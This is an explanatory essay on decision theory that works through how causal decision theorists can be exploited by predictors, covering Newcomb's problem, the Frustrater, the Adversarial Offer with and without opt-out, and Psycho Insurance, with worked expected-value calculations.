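# How agents that ignore correlations between their choices and outcomes can be exploited

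## The decision rule under test and what counts as exploiting it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. The usual answer is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the products, and taking the option with the highest total. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an option by what it would cause, holding fixed the agent's beliefs about everything the choice cannot affect. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an option by the outcome the agent should expect on learning that it has chosen that option. The two rules agree on most everyday choices, but they can disagree when a choice correlates with something it does not cause. An opponent who knows about the correlation may then be able to design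 offers that a CDT agent accepts at a loss.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Nozick (1969) first discussed it in print, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor forecast the agent's choice, then put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was "one box" and left it empty if the forecast was "both". The agent knows all this and that the predictor is usually right.

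| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

To compare the rules, let K stand for a full description of the relevant facts that the agent cannot affect. Here that is just whether the million is in the box. P(K) is the agent's credence in K, meaning its degree of belief. P(K | A) is its credence in K given that it chooses option A, and V(A, K) is the value of choosing A when K holds. Each rule sums over all the possible K:

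- CDT, the causal expectation of A: Σ P(K) × V(A, K)
- EDT, the conditional expectation of A: Σ P(K | A) × V(A, K)

The CDT formula is David Lewis's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lists several others, some of which use conditionals such as "if I took one box, the million would be there". They all lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem.

The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works out both sums for a predictor who is right with probability R, whichever choice the agent makes. If value is proportional to money, the conditional expectations are:

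- one box: R × $1,000,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

With R = 0.9, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. One box has the higher expected payoff whenever R exceeds 0.5005, so an EDT agent takes one box even when the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin flip. This threshold depends on the ratio of the two prizes, and would be 0.55 if the big prize were only ten times the small one.

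Let p be a CDT agent's unconditional credence that the million is there. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 for every value of p. The comparison doesn't depend on R, so a CDT agent takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

### What the causal formula leaves out

It would be easy to conclude that a CDT agent has failed to notice the correlation. That isn't so. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, shows where the knowledge goes. Let b be the agent's credence that it will take both boxes. With R = 0.9, its credence that the million is there is 0.9 − 0.8b, so the causal expectations become:

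- one box: $900,000 − $800,000b
- both boxes: $901,000 − $800,000b

An agent sure of taking both boxes has b = 1 and expects $101,000, the same figure that EDT assigns to that choice. It knows that the opaque box will probably be empty, but it applies the same credence to the option it is rejecting, and so calculates that taking one box would have yielded $100,000. It doesn't replace P(K) with P(K | A), which would let the credence differ between options. The agent may therefore know of the correlation, but its rule gives that knowledge no weight in ranking the options. The value of b doesn't affect the ranking in Newcomb's problem, but it matters a great deal when neither option is better in every state.

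Causalists leave the step out on purpose. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates why with a smoker who believes that a single gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and that smoking itself does no harm. This person values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10. If the chance of cancer is 80% given smoking and 20% given abstaining, the conditional expectations are −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. EDT therefore seems to favour giving up a harmless pleasure because smoking would be bad news about one's genes. Causalists call this "managing the news". The same textbook imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box in Newcomb's problem and would advise taking both boxes whatever it contains.

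Gallow, a causalist, accepts all of this for Newcomb's problem but still thinks orthodox CDT discards too much evidence. A choice can be evidence of how good the world already is, and Gallow would ignore that evidence. But it can also be evidence of how much good the choice itself would do, which seems worth having.

An EDT agent takes just one box only if its choice is still correlated with the prediction given everything it knows about itself. Neal illustrates this with a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger. An oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Her decision then gives her no further evidence about the box, and EDT, like CDT, has her take both. Some defenders of EDT hold that agents are always in this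 position, because they can feel their own inclination before they act and that inclination already reflects whatever the predictor saw. Gallow replies that people may lack such access to their own minds, or may have it and still not know which choice their inclinations will produce. A test of CDT therefore needs an offer where the choice is informative even to the person making it.

Logical decision theory is a family of rules, including functional and updateless decision theory, that treat a choice as the output of a procedure that may also run elsewhere, such as in the predictor's model of the agent. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Newcomb's Problem* states the principle as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." That output determines both what the agent takes and what the predictor foresaw, so the agent takes one box. Arbital's *Introduction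 to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* uses voting as an everyday example. Someone tempted to stay home on election day can count the effect of losing one vote, or of losing the votes of everyone who reasons similarly enough to stay home too.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The obvious argument against CDT is that two-boxers win less. Over many rounds with a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that "when we made our choices, there were no millions to be had." He argued that the predictor had set the riches aside for people who choose irrationally, and he agreed with Allan Gibbard and William Harper that the difference in winnings proves nothing about which choice is rational. James Joyce gave the same reply in 1999.

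In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells illustrates the reply with a variant in which an observer puts the million in the box if the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and gets rich. Green, who doesn't, takes both boxes and makes $1,000 a month. Nobody would infer that Blue chooses well, since Blue leaves $1,000 behind each time. Now suppose that the predictor in the original problem uses a brain scan and rewards some neural property that one-boxers tend to have. Wells thinks the two cases are alike, and that one-boxers get rich because they have the property.

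The analogy is imperfect because Green knows the colour of her own eyes, so she should take both boxes under EDT too, as Wells notes. Nobody in Newcomb's problem knows the result of their scan. An evidentialist can agree that wealth is sometimes a poor guide to who chose well, but deny that it is in Newcomb's problem.

Whether it is fair to compare the bank balances of one-boxers and two-boxers depends on when two agents count as facing the same choice. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between two contestants, the one-boxer says that they do when they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires, which would make the comparison fair. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on the same argument, Schwarz would also hold fixed every relevant fact outside the agent's control, including what is in the box, and two-boxers then always come out $1,000 ahead. Schwarz admits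 to having no argument for this standard that would persuade an opponent, and thinks that the other side has none either.

Lewis had reached much the same place by another route. He tried to show one-boxers that a predictor could do to them what Newcomb's predictor does to two-boxers. Suppose the predictor announces that from now on the million goes to whoever makes the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. If the agent believes the announcement, that choice now has the higher conditional expectation, so it is no longer irrational by EDT's standard, and the story contradicts itself. Only a surprise could do the trick, and two-boxers can't plead surprise. Lewis called the result a standoff. (Later authors did find other set-ups in which EDT agents end up poorer.)

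Wealth can still be good evidence when opportunities are equal. In another of Wells's cases, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and the agent can pay $3,000 for the box or take it for free. Agents who pay lose an average of $2,000 a round, while those who take it for free gain an average of $1,000. Everyone faces the same odds, so the gap reflects how they choose.

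### Paying when one could walk away

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for a case in which a CDT agent gives money away although it could have refused and kept everything. Such a case would be harder to dismiss with the reply about unequal opportunity. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem ends up poorer than someone else, but hands over nothing and leaves with at least $1,000. The predictor can't recover the money by charging an entrance fee, because a CDT agent foresees the empty box and won't pay more than $1,000 to play.

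Being exploited is stronger evidence against a decision theory than merely ending up poorer than a rival. Any theory will do worse than some rival in a world that pays people for following the rival, but such payments don't make anyone else hand over money they could have kept. Two-boxers can also truthfully say that there was no million to be had, but an agent that pays and loses can't say that about breaking even, because it could have refused whatever the predictor had done. A causalist can still maintain that the purchase was the best choice in the agent's own judgement at the time, though that is a different and more awkward defence.

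Exploitability also matters in practice, because someone has a reason to make an offer that turns a profit. Nobody is likely to offer anyone the boxes in Newcomb's problem, so a person who thinks CDT gets that problem wrong might still follow CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer's proposed example of a profitable offer is the Adversarial Offer, in which a seller sells boxes filled according to a prediction of the buyer's choice.

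### Conditions of a fair test

Sjölander (2026) complains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that authors often declare one decision theory better than another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. The complaint applies to exploitation too, since almost anyone will lose money if the set-up is unfair enough.

A loss counts as exploitation only if the agent knows the rules, including how accurate the predictor is and what offers will come later. Oesterheld and Conitzer insist on this throughout. Losing to a surprise shows only that the agent lacked information. The agent must also be able to refuse without losing anything. A mugging victim loses money whatever decision theory they follow, so the loss is not evidence against their theory.

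For the test to be fair, payoffs must depend on what the agent chooses, or on a forecast of that choice, and not on which theory the agent holds. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which guests with a record of endorsing CDT order from a five-star menu, while EDT's supporters choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The difference in food is not evidence about which choices are rational. The condition is slightly harder to apply when a predictor is involved, because an agent's theory is excellent evidence of how it will behave, and Neal expects a good predictor to rely on it heavily. The test is still fair if the predictor uses the theory only to forecast the choice. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor mistakenly expects a CDT agent to take one box, the million is there as it would be for anyone else, and the agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000.

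Finally, the opponent must not have decisive private information. A bookmaker who has already watched the race can beat any bettor, whatever their decision rule. A seller who has predicted the buyer's choice might seem to have the same advantage, so Oesterheld and Conitzer have an outside predictor fill the boxes and pass them to a seller who never looks inside. The seller and buyer then know the same things about the contents.

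### Expected loss, Dutch book and money pump

An expected loss is a loss on average, so a lucky agent may escape it. Paying $1 for a ticket that returns $1.80 if a fair coin lands heads loses ten cents on average, though half of the buyers come out ahead. Expected loss has a weakness as evidence against CDT when the odds depend on what the agent chooses. The average is then the conditional expectation, and Wells objects that judging a choice by it assumes EDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that the two sides disagree partly about what "expectation" means.

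A Dutch book avoids the difficulty. It is a set of bets or offers, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain and also 60% confident that it won't. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They have spent $1.20 and will get back $1 in either case, so they are certain to lose 20 cents. Both sides can agree on that loss without settling which expectation is right.

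A money pump is a sequence of choices, each approved by the agent's own rule, that leaves the agent poorer with nothing in return. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. Starting with an apple, they will pay a cent to swap it for cherries, another to swap the cherries for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. An agent that knows the whole sequence in advance may turn down the first swap, so a pump counts against the agent's rule only if the agent has this knowledge and trades anyway.

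## Designing one offer that loses the agent money on average

The best-known early example of a predictor working against the agent is *Death in Damascus*, a decision problem based on an old story. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) recounts the story, in which a man meets Death in Damascus and Death says he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there because their appointment was always in Aleppo. In the decision problem, the man knows that Death works from an appointment book written weeks ago using highly reliable predictions. The man dies if the book lists the city he is in and lives if it lists the other one.

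Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, counts survival as 100 and death as 0. The causal expectations are then:

- stay in Damascus: 100 × credence that the book says Aleppo
- flee to Aleppo: 100 × credence that the book says Damascus

If the man is 70% confident that the book says Aleppo, staying is worth 70 and fleeing is worth 30. But once he expects to stay, he must conclude that the book probably says Damascus, so fleeing looks better. Once he expects to flee, staying looks better again. Each choice is unstable, meaning that it looks worse than an alternative as soon as the agent expects to make it. EDT avoids these reversals. If the book is never wrong, both cities are worth 0 under EDT, so he can pick either.

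The instability is awkward for CDT, but it doesn't leave the man worse off. He has no safe option, so he will probably die whatever rule he follows, and nobody makes money from his indecision.

### A safe option that CDT won't take

*Why Take Both Boxes?* (Spencer and Wells, 2017) adds a safe option in a problem called the Frustrater. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The day before, a reliable predictor divided $100 between the boxes, aiming to frustrate the agent. *Newcomb, Frustrated* (Borchert and Spencer, 2024) describes the Frustrater as a variant of Arif Ahmed's problem Dicing with Death.

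| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

CDT agents never take the envelope. The boxes together hold $100 whatever the predictor forecast, so their causal expectations add up to $100 and at least one must be $50 or more. Yet CDT agents almost always end up with $0, as Spencer notes in *An argument against causal decision theory*, because the predictor almost always foresees which box they will take.

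Spencer and Wells think rationality requires taking the envelope in the Frustrater, even though they defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They distinguish the cases by how much money is available to each agent. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually choose in a room with over a million dollars, and two-boxers in a room with $1,000. In the Frustrater, every agent chooses in a room with $140.

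In one variant, the agent presses a white or a black button, using either hand, to win the contents of the matching box. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expects the agent not to choose and left the other empty. Using the right hand earns a $5 bonus, but the predictor is 90% accurate about right-handed presses and only 50% accurate about left-handed ones. A CDT agent always uses the right hand, since that adds $5 wherever the money is. Right-handers average $15 and left-handers average $50, although the total on offer is always $105.

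Solomon suspects that the envelope appeals to people simply because it is safe, and shows that a risk-averse form of CDT can take it. He uses Lara Buchak's formula, which gives less weight to better outcomes, for instance by squaring the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor forecast the envelope and a 25% chance that it forecast each box. Each box is then worth only $31.25, which is less than the envelope. But an agent who is confident enough that the predictor forecast the envelope will still take a box.

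An agent can't lose money in the Frustrater, because the boxes are free and the worst result is an empty one. A small change makes a loss possible. The agent starts with $40 of its own instead of the envelope, and each box costs $40. A CDT agent still values at least one box at $50, so it buys one and nearly always loses the $40.

### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer has much the same structure, with smaller sums and a less accurate predictor. A buyer may buy one of two boxes, B1 or B2, for $1, or buy nothing. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. The buyer and seller both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about the average amount of money he will get, and he has no coin or other randomising device whose outcome she can't predict.

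| Seller's prediction | In B1 | In B2 | Buyer's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| He buys B1 | $0 | $3 | p1 |
| He buys B2 | $3 | $0 | p2 |
| He buys nothing | $3 | $3 | p0 |

Whichever box the buyer chooses, there is only a 25% chance that the seller failed to predict his choice and put $3 inside. She receives $1 and pays out an average of 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, for an average profit of $0.25 per sale. The buyer's expected gain conditional on buying either box is therefore −$0.25, so he would keep his dollar if he followed EDT.

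CDT instead uses the credences he has before taking his own choice into account. These are in the last column of the table, and they must satisfy p0 + p1 + p2 = 1. The rest follows in a few steps:

1. B1 has money in it if the seller predicted B2 or nothing, which has probability p0 + p2. For B2 the probability is p0 + p1.
2. These two probabilities add up to 2p0 + p1 + p2, which equals 1 + p0.
3. Since p0 can't be negative, the sum is at least 1, so the two probabilities can't both be below 1/2.
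4. At least one box therefore has a causal expectation of 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, after subtracting the price.

Buying nothing is worth $0, so CDT recommends buying a box. The proof holds for any credences, so revising his beliefs about what the seller predicted doesn't help him. Suppose he becomes sure that he will buy B1. He then values B1 at −$0.25 and B2, which he thinks has at least a 75% chance of holding $3, at $1.25 or more. If he becomes sure that he will buy nothing, p0 rises to 0.75 and he values at least one box at about $1.62 or more. Every option is unstable, as in Damascus, but here one of the options is to walk away for free, and an agent who follows CDT never takes it.

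The buyer knows all this in advance. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty and worth less than a dollar. (Oesterheld and Conitzer also have a two-stage version, in which a buyer who foresees this pays a fee to avoid the offer.)

A causalist might reply that refusing is no better, because the seller has usually foreseen the refusal and filled both boxes, and buying either one would have made a profit of $2. That is true, but nobody can regularly collect that profit from a seller who predicts well, because she would probably have expected a person inclined to buy to do so.

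### Armstrong's repeated game

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, devised a similar problem with repeated rounds. In each round, the player says "zero", "one" or "leave". Saying "leave" ends the game with no loss of utility. If the player says "zero" or "one", the result depends on whether a predictor called Omega correctly forecast that choice. If the forecast was right, the player loses 1 unit of utility and the game continues. If it was wrong, the player wins 3 units and the game ends.

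A CDT player says whichever word it thinks Omega is less likely to have forecast. It gives itself at least a 50% chance of winning, so it expects to gain at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 and plays. If it loses, it repeats the calculation and plays again. Against an Omega with accuracy R, a player who stays until it wins first loses R/(1 − R) rounds on average, for an average total of 3 − R/(1 − R). That total is zero at 75% accuracy, −6 at 90% and −96 at 99%, and against a perfect predictor the player loses every round.

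Armstrong describes this as an inability to learn, because a CDT agent can discover that Omega predicts other agents well, but never that Omega predicts it well. A commenter in *Since when does CDT include backtracking on noticing other people's predictive inconsistency?* objects that the example shows a mistake in the agent's beliefs rather than in its decision theory. But the agent's beliefs can be perfectly accurate. After fifty losses, it may be almost certain that it will lose the next round too. CDT doesn't use that knowledge when comparing "zero" or "one" with "leave".

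Armstrong's calculation treats each round separately, but a player may look ahead. One who expects to keep playing against a 90% accurate Omega should expect to lose 6 more units in later rounds, so losing now means losing 7 in total. If the player thinks "zero" and "one" are equally likely forecasts, playing is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 7 = −2, and a CDT player leaves. A player who plans to leave after one more try still values that try at 1, and may keep having one more try indefinitely. The Adversarial Offer is a cleaner test because the result doesn't depend on what the buyer expects to do later.

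### How accurate the seller must be

The seller can profit on average even if her predictions are right less than 75% of the time. A CDT buyer will take one of the two boxes, so the seller would be right half of the time by guessing at random. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any accuracy above that is enough if she adjusts the prize.

Let the seller's accuracy be 1/2 + e and the prize be X dollars. The buyer's causal expectation for the better box is at least X/2 − 1, which is positive if X is more than $2. The seller's average profit is 1 − (1/2 − e)X, which is positive if X is less than 2/(1 − 2e). Some prizes meet both conditions whenever e is above zero. If e = 0.05, the prize can be anything between $2 and about $2.22. With a prize of $2.10, the buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average.

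| Accuracy | Prize must be between | Example prize | CDT values a box at, at least | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2.00 and $2.04 | $2.02 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| 55% | $2.00 and $2.22 | $2.10 | $0.05 | $0.055 |
| 75% | $2.00 and $4.00 | $3.00 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| 90% | $2.00 and $10.00 | $3.00 | $0.50 | $0.70 |

The seller's average profit on each $1 sale rises towards 2e as the prize falls towards $2, so a seller who predicts with 55% accuracy can make nearly 10 cents per sale. A very weak predictor can therefore exploit a CDT agent, but needs many sales to earn much.

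These figures assume a risk-neutral buyer. A buyer who squares probabilities, as in Solomon's example, would treat a 50% chance of a prize as 25%. The prize would then have to exceed $4 to guarantee a sale, and the seller would need to be right more than 75% of the time to make a profit. This risk aversion protects the buyer from less accurate sellers, but a seller with 90% accuracy could still offer $5 and make 50 cents on average.

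### Whether anyone could predict that well

The most convincing defence of CDT would be that nobody can design such an offer because nobody can predict a CDT agent. But the seller needs so little accuracy that this defence works only if she cannot predict the buyer at all.

Most people don't choose unpredictably. Rock-paper-scissors is a good comparison because each player wants to avoid the move that the opponent expects. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online bot that predicts people's next moves from their past ones. In October 2020, its published tally covered roughly 2.2 million rounds. The bot had won 1.61 rounds for every one it lost, or about 62% of the rounds that weren't ties. The players had little reason to play carefully, so they may have been easier to predict than someone with money at stake.

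The game becomes an exploitative offer if the bot's owner pays $6 whenever the human wins and collects $5 whenever the human loses. For each move the bot might make, one human reply wins, one loses and one ties. The causal expected payoffs of the three replies therefore always add up to $1, so at least one is 33 cents or more, and a CDT player accepts the offer. At the bot's recorded rate of success, the player would lose an average of about 79 cents per round that isn't a tie.

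A seller who has the source code of a deterministic computer program can work out exactly what it will do, however clever it is. This undermines the defence that a predictable buyer isn't really following CDT because following it properly includes outthinking the seller. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the defence would imply that no such program can follow CDT, which they find unsatisfactory. In principle, the same goes for any physical agent that chooses deterministically, since a predictor could copy it atom by atom. Tossing a coin that the seller can't predict would change the buyer's position, but CDT never strictly prefers to toss one.

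Causalists have a subtler reply when the predictor runs a copy of the agent. Neal argues that predicting people almost perfectly in Newcomb's problem would require simulating their thoughts. Someone choosing between the boxes then couldn't tell whether they were the real participant or the simulation, and if they were the simulation, their choice would cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. A CDT agent would therefore take one box. A causalist could say something similar about a seller who runs the buyer's code, but not about one who uses statistics to predict with 55% accuracy.

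### A predictor that uses statistics

Neal describes how such a predictor could work with present-day methods. It would sort people into categories and use data on how often people in each category take one box. For instance, it could sort them by whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³, which gives sixteen categories. Height can help with the prediction if it correlates with something that causes people to take one box, even if height itself doesn't.

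One of Neal's hypothetical examples divides people into two categories. The first contains 80% of people, and 5% of them take one box. The second contains the other 20%, and 55% of them take one box. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, it is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can equalize these figures by forecasting one box for everyone in the small category and for a random 13.9% of people in the large category. It is then right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

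Collecting the data would take some dishonesty. People often don't do what they say they would, so the predictor has to watch them make what they believe is a real choice. Neal suggests bribing people to pose as past participants and vouch for an accuracy that the predictor hasn't yet achieved. If the resulting data can't support that accuracy, the predictor claims a lower one and tries again, until the claim is true.

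The closest thing to a real trial is a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They told 40 people that a program developed at MIT had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and 65% took one box. The program didn't exist, but they found afterwards that a simple rule based on those earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks this is probably an overestimate, because they picked the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. The stakes were only about a dollar.

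This is good evidence that a predictor could tell one-boxers from two-boxers, but the seller in the Adversarial Offer has a harder task. Knowing that a person follows CDT is enough to predict that they will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but not whether they will buy B1 or B2. The seller would need data on which box each kind of buyer chooses, and those buyers would be trying to avoid the box she expects. The rock-paper-scissors results are more relevant because those players are also trying to avoid being predicted.

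### When self-knowledge removes the correlation

An agent may learn nothing from its own choice, even when the predictor is reliable. The standard example is a smoker whose gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. The "tickle defence" of EDT is that the smoker can already feel this desire, or tickle, which is evidence of the gene, so going on to smoke provides no further evidence.

Let T be what the agent knows about its own desires and inclinations. According to the defence, P(K | A and T) = P(K | T) for every state K and option A. If so, the conditional expectation gives each state the same weight for every option, as CDT does, and the two rules agree.

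This works if the common cause affects the choice only through beliefs and desires that the agent is aware of. Neal points out that the cause could also affect which decision rule people use. If everyone had the same desire to smoke, and the gene made people more likely to reason as causalists, there would be no tickle to notice beforehand. The philosopher Ellery Eells had ruled this out because he thought rational people all use the same rule. Neal answers that many people make mistakes about decision theory and persist in them for decades.

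How much self-knowledge matters depends on what the agent knows about the predictor. Participants who know their category and how the predictor treats it learn nothing more about the box from their choice, but the correlation is unaffected if they don't know their category because it depends on something like a gene variant. Neal also calculates cases in between, for a 70% accurate predictor and participants who start with no idea how people in each category choose. If one category contains 80% of people and the other 20%, someone who knows they are in the larger one should be 72% confident that the predictor got them right, and someone in the smaller one 63%. A participant with some private trait that only one person in five shares may be only 56% confident, which is still well above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to favour one box.

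The tickle defence would help the buyer in the Adversarial Offer if the seller had predicted only his first inclination. If he felt drawn to B1, he could infer that B1 was probably empty, buy B2 instead and usually make $2. EDT would then agree with CDT that he should buy. But the seller's predictions would usually be wrong, which contradicts the assumption that both of them know she is right 75% of the time. She must be predicting his final choice, including any last-minute switch. The buyer therefore loses money on average only if he can't tell which box he will choose before he decides, or if he can tell but the seller's prediction still tends to match his final choice.

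### Whether such cases are relevant

A causalist could accept that the offer is possible but deny that it matters, because CDT was never meant for such situations. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this objection to complaining that someone has tested a car underwater. They admit that there is little to say against the objection, but doubt that many decision theorists will want to use it, because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to illustrate CDT's merits. If CDT doesn't apply to predictable agents, people will still want a theory that does, especially for computer programs.

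The seller's potential profit also counts against the objection. She doesn't need to reject CDT herself, because selling the boxes is profitable under either decision rule.

Similar problems can arise without a seller. Spencer and Wells describe a commuter who can drive home on highway A or highway B, or take a ferry. One highway is always slightly faster than the ferry and the other much slower. The commuter expects other drivers to think the same way, so whichever highway the commuter chooses is probably the congested one. However, a CDT commuter with no idea which highway is faster would sensibly take the ferry. The example works better if the possible gain from driving is larger than the possible loss. If the ferry takes 60 minutes, the clear highway 30 and the congested one 80, the two highways average 55 minutes. CDT then always favours driving, and the drive takes 80 minutes most evenings.

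## Adding a second choice so that the loss is certain

A causalist may not be troubled by the average loss of 25 cents in the Adversarial Offer, because it is a conditional expectation. A certain loss would be harder to dispute. If the seller never made a mistake, the loss would already be certain, because the buyer would pay $1 for an empty box every time. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain even when the seller is right only 75% of the time, by giving the buyer a second decision.

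The simplest idea is to offer the buyer a refund for a fee. Once he has bought a box for $1, he thinks it has a 25% chance of holding $3, so it is worth 75 cents to him. If the seller then offers to take the box back and return his dollar minus 10 cents, he accepts, because a certain loss of 10 cents is better than an average loss of 25. He ends up with no box and 10 cents less than he started with. But this works only if the refund offer is a surprise. A buyer who knows about it in advance can foresee that he will return whatever he buys. Buying would then cost him 10 cents more than refusing, so a buyer who follows CDT will refuse.

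### Paying to cancel tomorrow's offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra choice before the Adversarial Offer instead. In their Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's offer if the buyer pays her $0.20. He knows the whole schedule. She doesn't try to predict whether he will pay on Monday, and he can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday.

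A buyer who follows CDT reasons like this on Monday:

1. If he doesn't pay, he will buy a box on Tuesday, though he may not know yet which one.
2. Whichever box he buys will have a 25% chance of holding $3, so he should expect to gain 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.
3. Paying the seller costs only $0.20, so he pays.

He loses the 20 cents whatever the seller predicted, although he could have refused both offers and kept all his money.

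The figure in step 2 comes from CDT, although it looks like something only an evidentialist would use. As Solomon explains, an agent following CDT ignores the correlation only when ranking its present options. It treats a future action like any other future event and values it using conditional probabilities.

The buyer can therefore value a purchase differently on Monday and Tuesday, even though his beliefs about the boxes haven't changed. Suppose he thinks the seller is equally likely to have predicted B1 or B2 and is certain she didn't predict a refusal. On Tuesday, he gives each box a 50% chance of holding $3, so buying either one is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. On Monday, he considers how likely he is to buy each box given her prediction. If she predicted B1, there is a 75% chance that he will buy B1 and lose $1, and a 25% chance that he will buy B2 and gain $2. That averages −$0.25,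 and the average is the same if she predicted B2, so he values buying a box at 75 cents less on Monday than on Tuesday.

This makes the loss harder for a causalist to dismiss, because on Monday the buyer himself accepts the disputed figure and decides to pay based on it.

Any fee below 25 cents would work. The seller would make more on average if the buyer turned down her Monday offer, so she gives up 5 cents in exchange for certainty. A less accurate seller can use the same scheme with a smaller fee. With 55% accuracy and a prize of $2.10, the buyer expects to lose 5.5 cents and would pay 5 cents to avoid it.

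Whether the buyer pays on Monday depends only on which decision rule he expects to follow on Tuesday. A buyer who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if he knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that his wife, who shares his beliefs and bank account, receives the Monday offer instead, and she pays too. But a buyer who followed CDT on Monday and expected to follow EDT on Tuesday would keep his 20 cents, because he would expect to refuse the boxes.

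Some people use the term "Dutch book" only when the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor, and they might object that this seller has inside information. Oesterheld and Conitzer's outside predictor answers this objection here too. The objection is even weaker here than in the one-step offer, because the seller's 20 cents doesn't depend on what the boxes contain.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that a causalist has to buy a box on Tuesday. He thinks an option is rational only if it still looks best when the agent chooses it, and none of Tuesday's three options passes that test. The buyer should therefore remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer can expect a profit on Tuesday and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, as the original case assumes, even indecision is unstable. Schwarz suggests that the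 norms of rationality may then neither permit nor forbid any of the options. Someone who expects to buy a box anyway would be right to pay the 20 cents, but CDT wouldn't have permitted buying the box. On this view, CDT doesn't recommend a certain loss, but it also can't recommend walking away, which is free and safe.

### Psycho Insurance

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, had already devised a two-stage problem with a guaranteed loss in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Schwarz describes it in *A dutch book against CDT?* as follows. An agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing costs $1 if a reliable predictor forecast that the agent would press, and earns $1 if the predictor forecast that the agent wouldn't. Before learning the result, the agent may bet that the forecast was right. The bet wins $0.50 if the forecast was right and loses $1.50 if it was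 wrong, so it is favourable if the predictor is more than 75% accurate.

| Plan | Forecast: press | Forecast: don't press |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, then don't bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, then don't bet | $0 | $0 |

One plan dominates another if it pays more whatever the predictor forecast. In both columns, "press, then bet" is 50 cents worse than doing neither, and "don't press, then bet" is 50 cents worse than "press, then don't bet", so both plans that include the bet are dominated. But an agent that trusts the predictor will want to bet when the time comes, whether it follows CDT or EDT.

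The agent's first choice depends on how far it looks ahead. A sophisticated chooser works out what it will do later and picks the best first step given that. A myopic chooser takes the first step of the plan that looks best now, without asking whether it will carry out the rest.

Let q be the agent's credence that the predictor forecast "press". A sophisticated CDT agent knows that it will bet, so it compares two values:

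- press: −$0.50
- don't press: $0.50 × (1 − q) − $1.50 × q = $0.50 − $2q

If q is above 0.5, pressing is better, so the agent presses, bets and loses exactly 50 cents, although it could have done neither and lost nothing. A myopic agent loses the same amount when q is below 0.5. It presses because it plans not to bet, but once it has pressed, it bets anyway. An EDT agent bets without pressing and gains an average of 30 cents if the predictor is 90% accurate.

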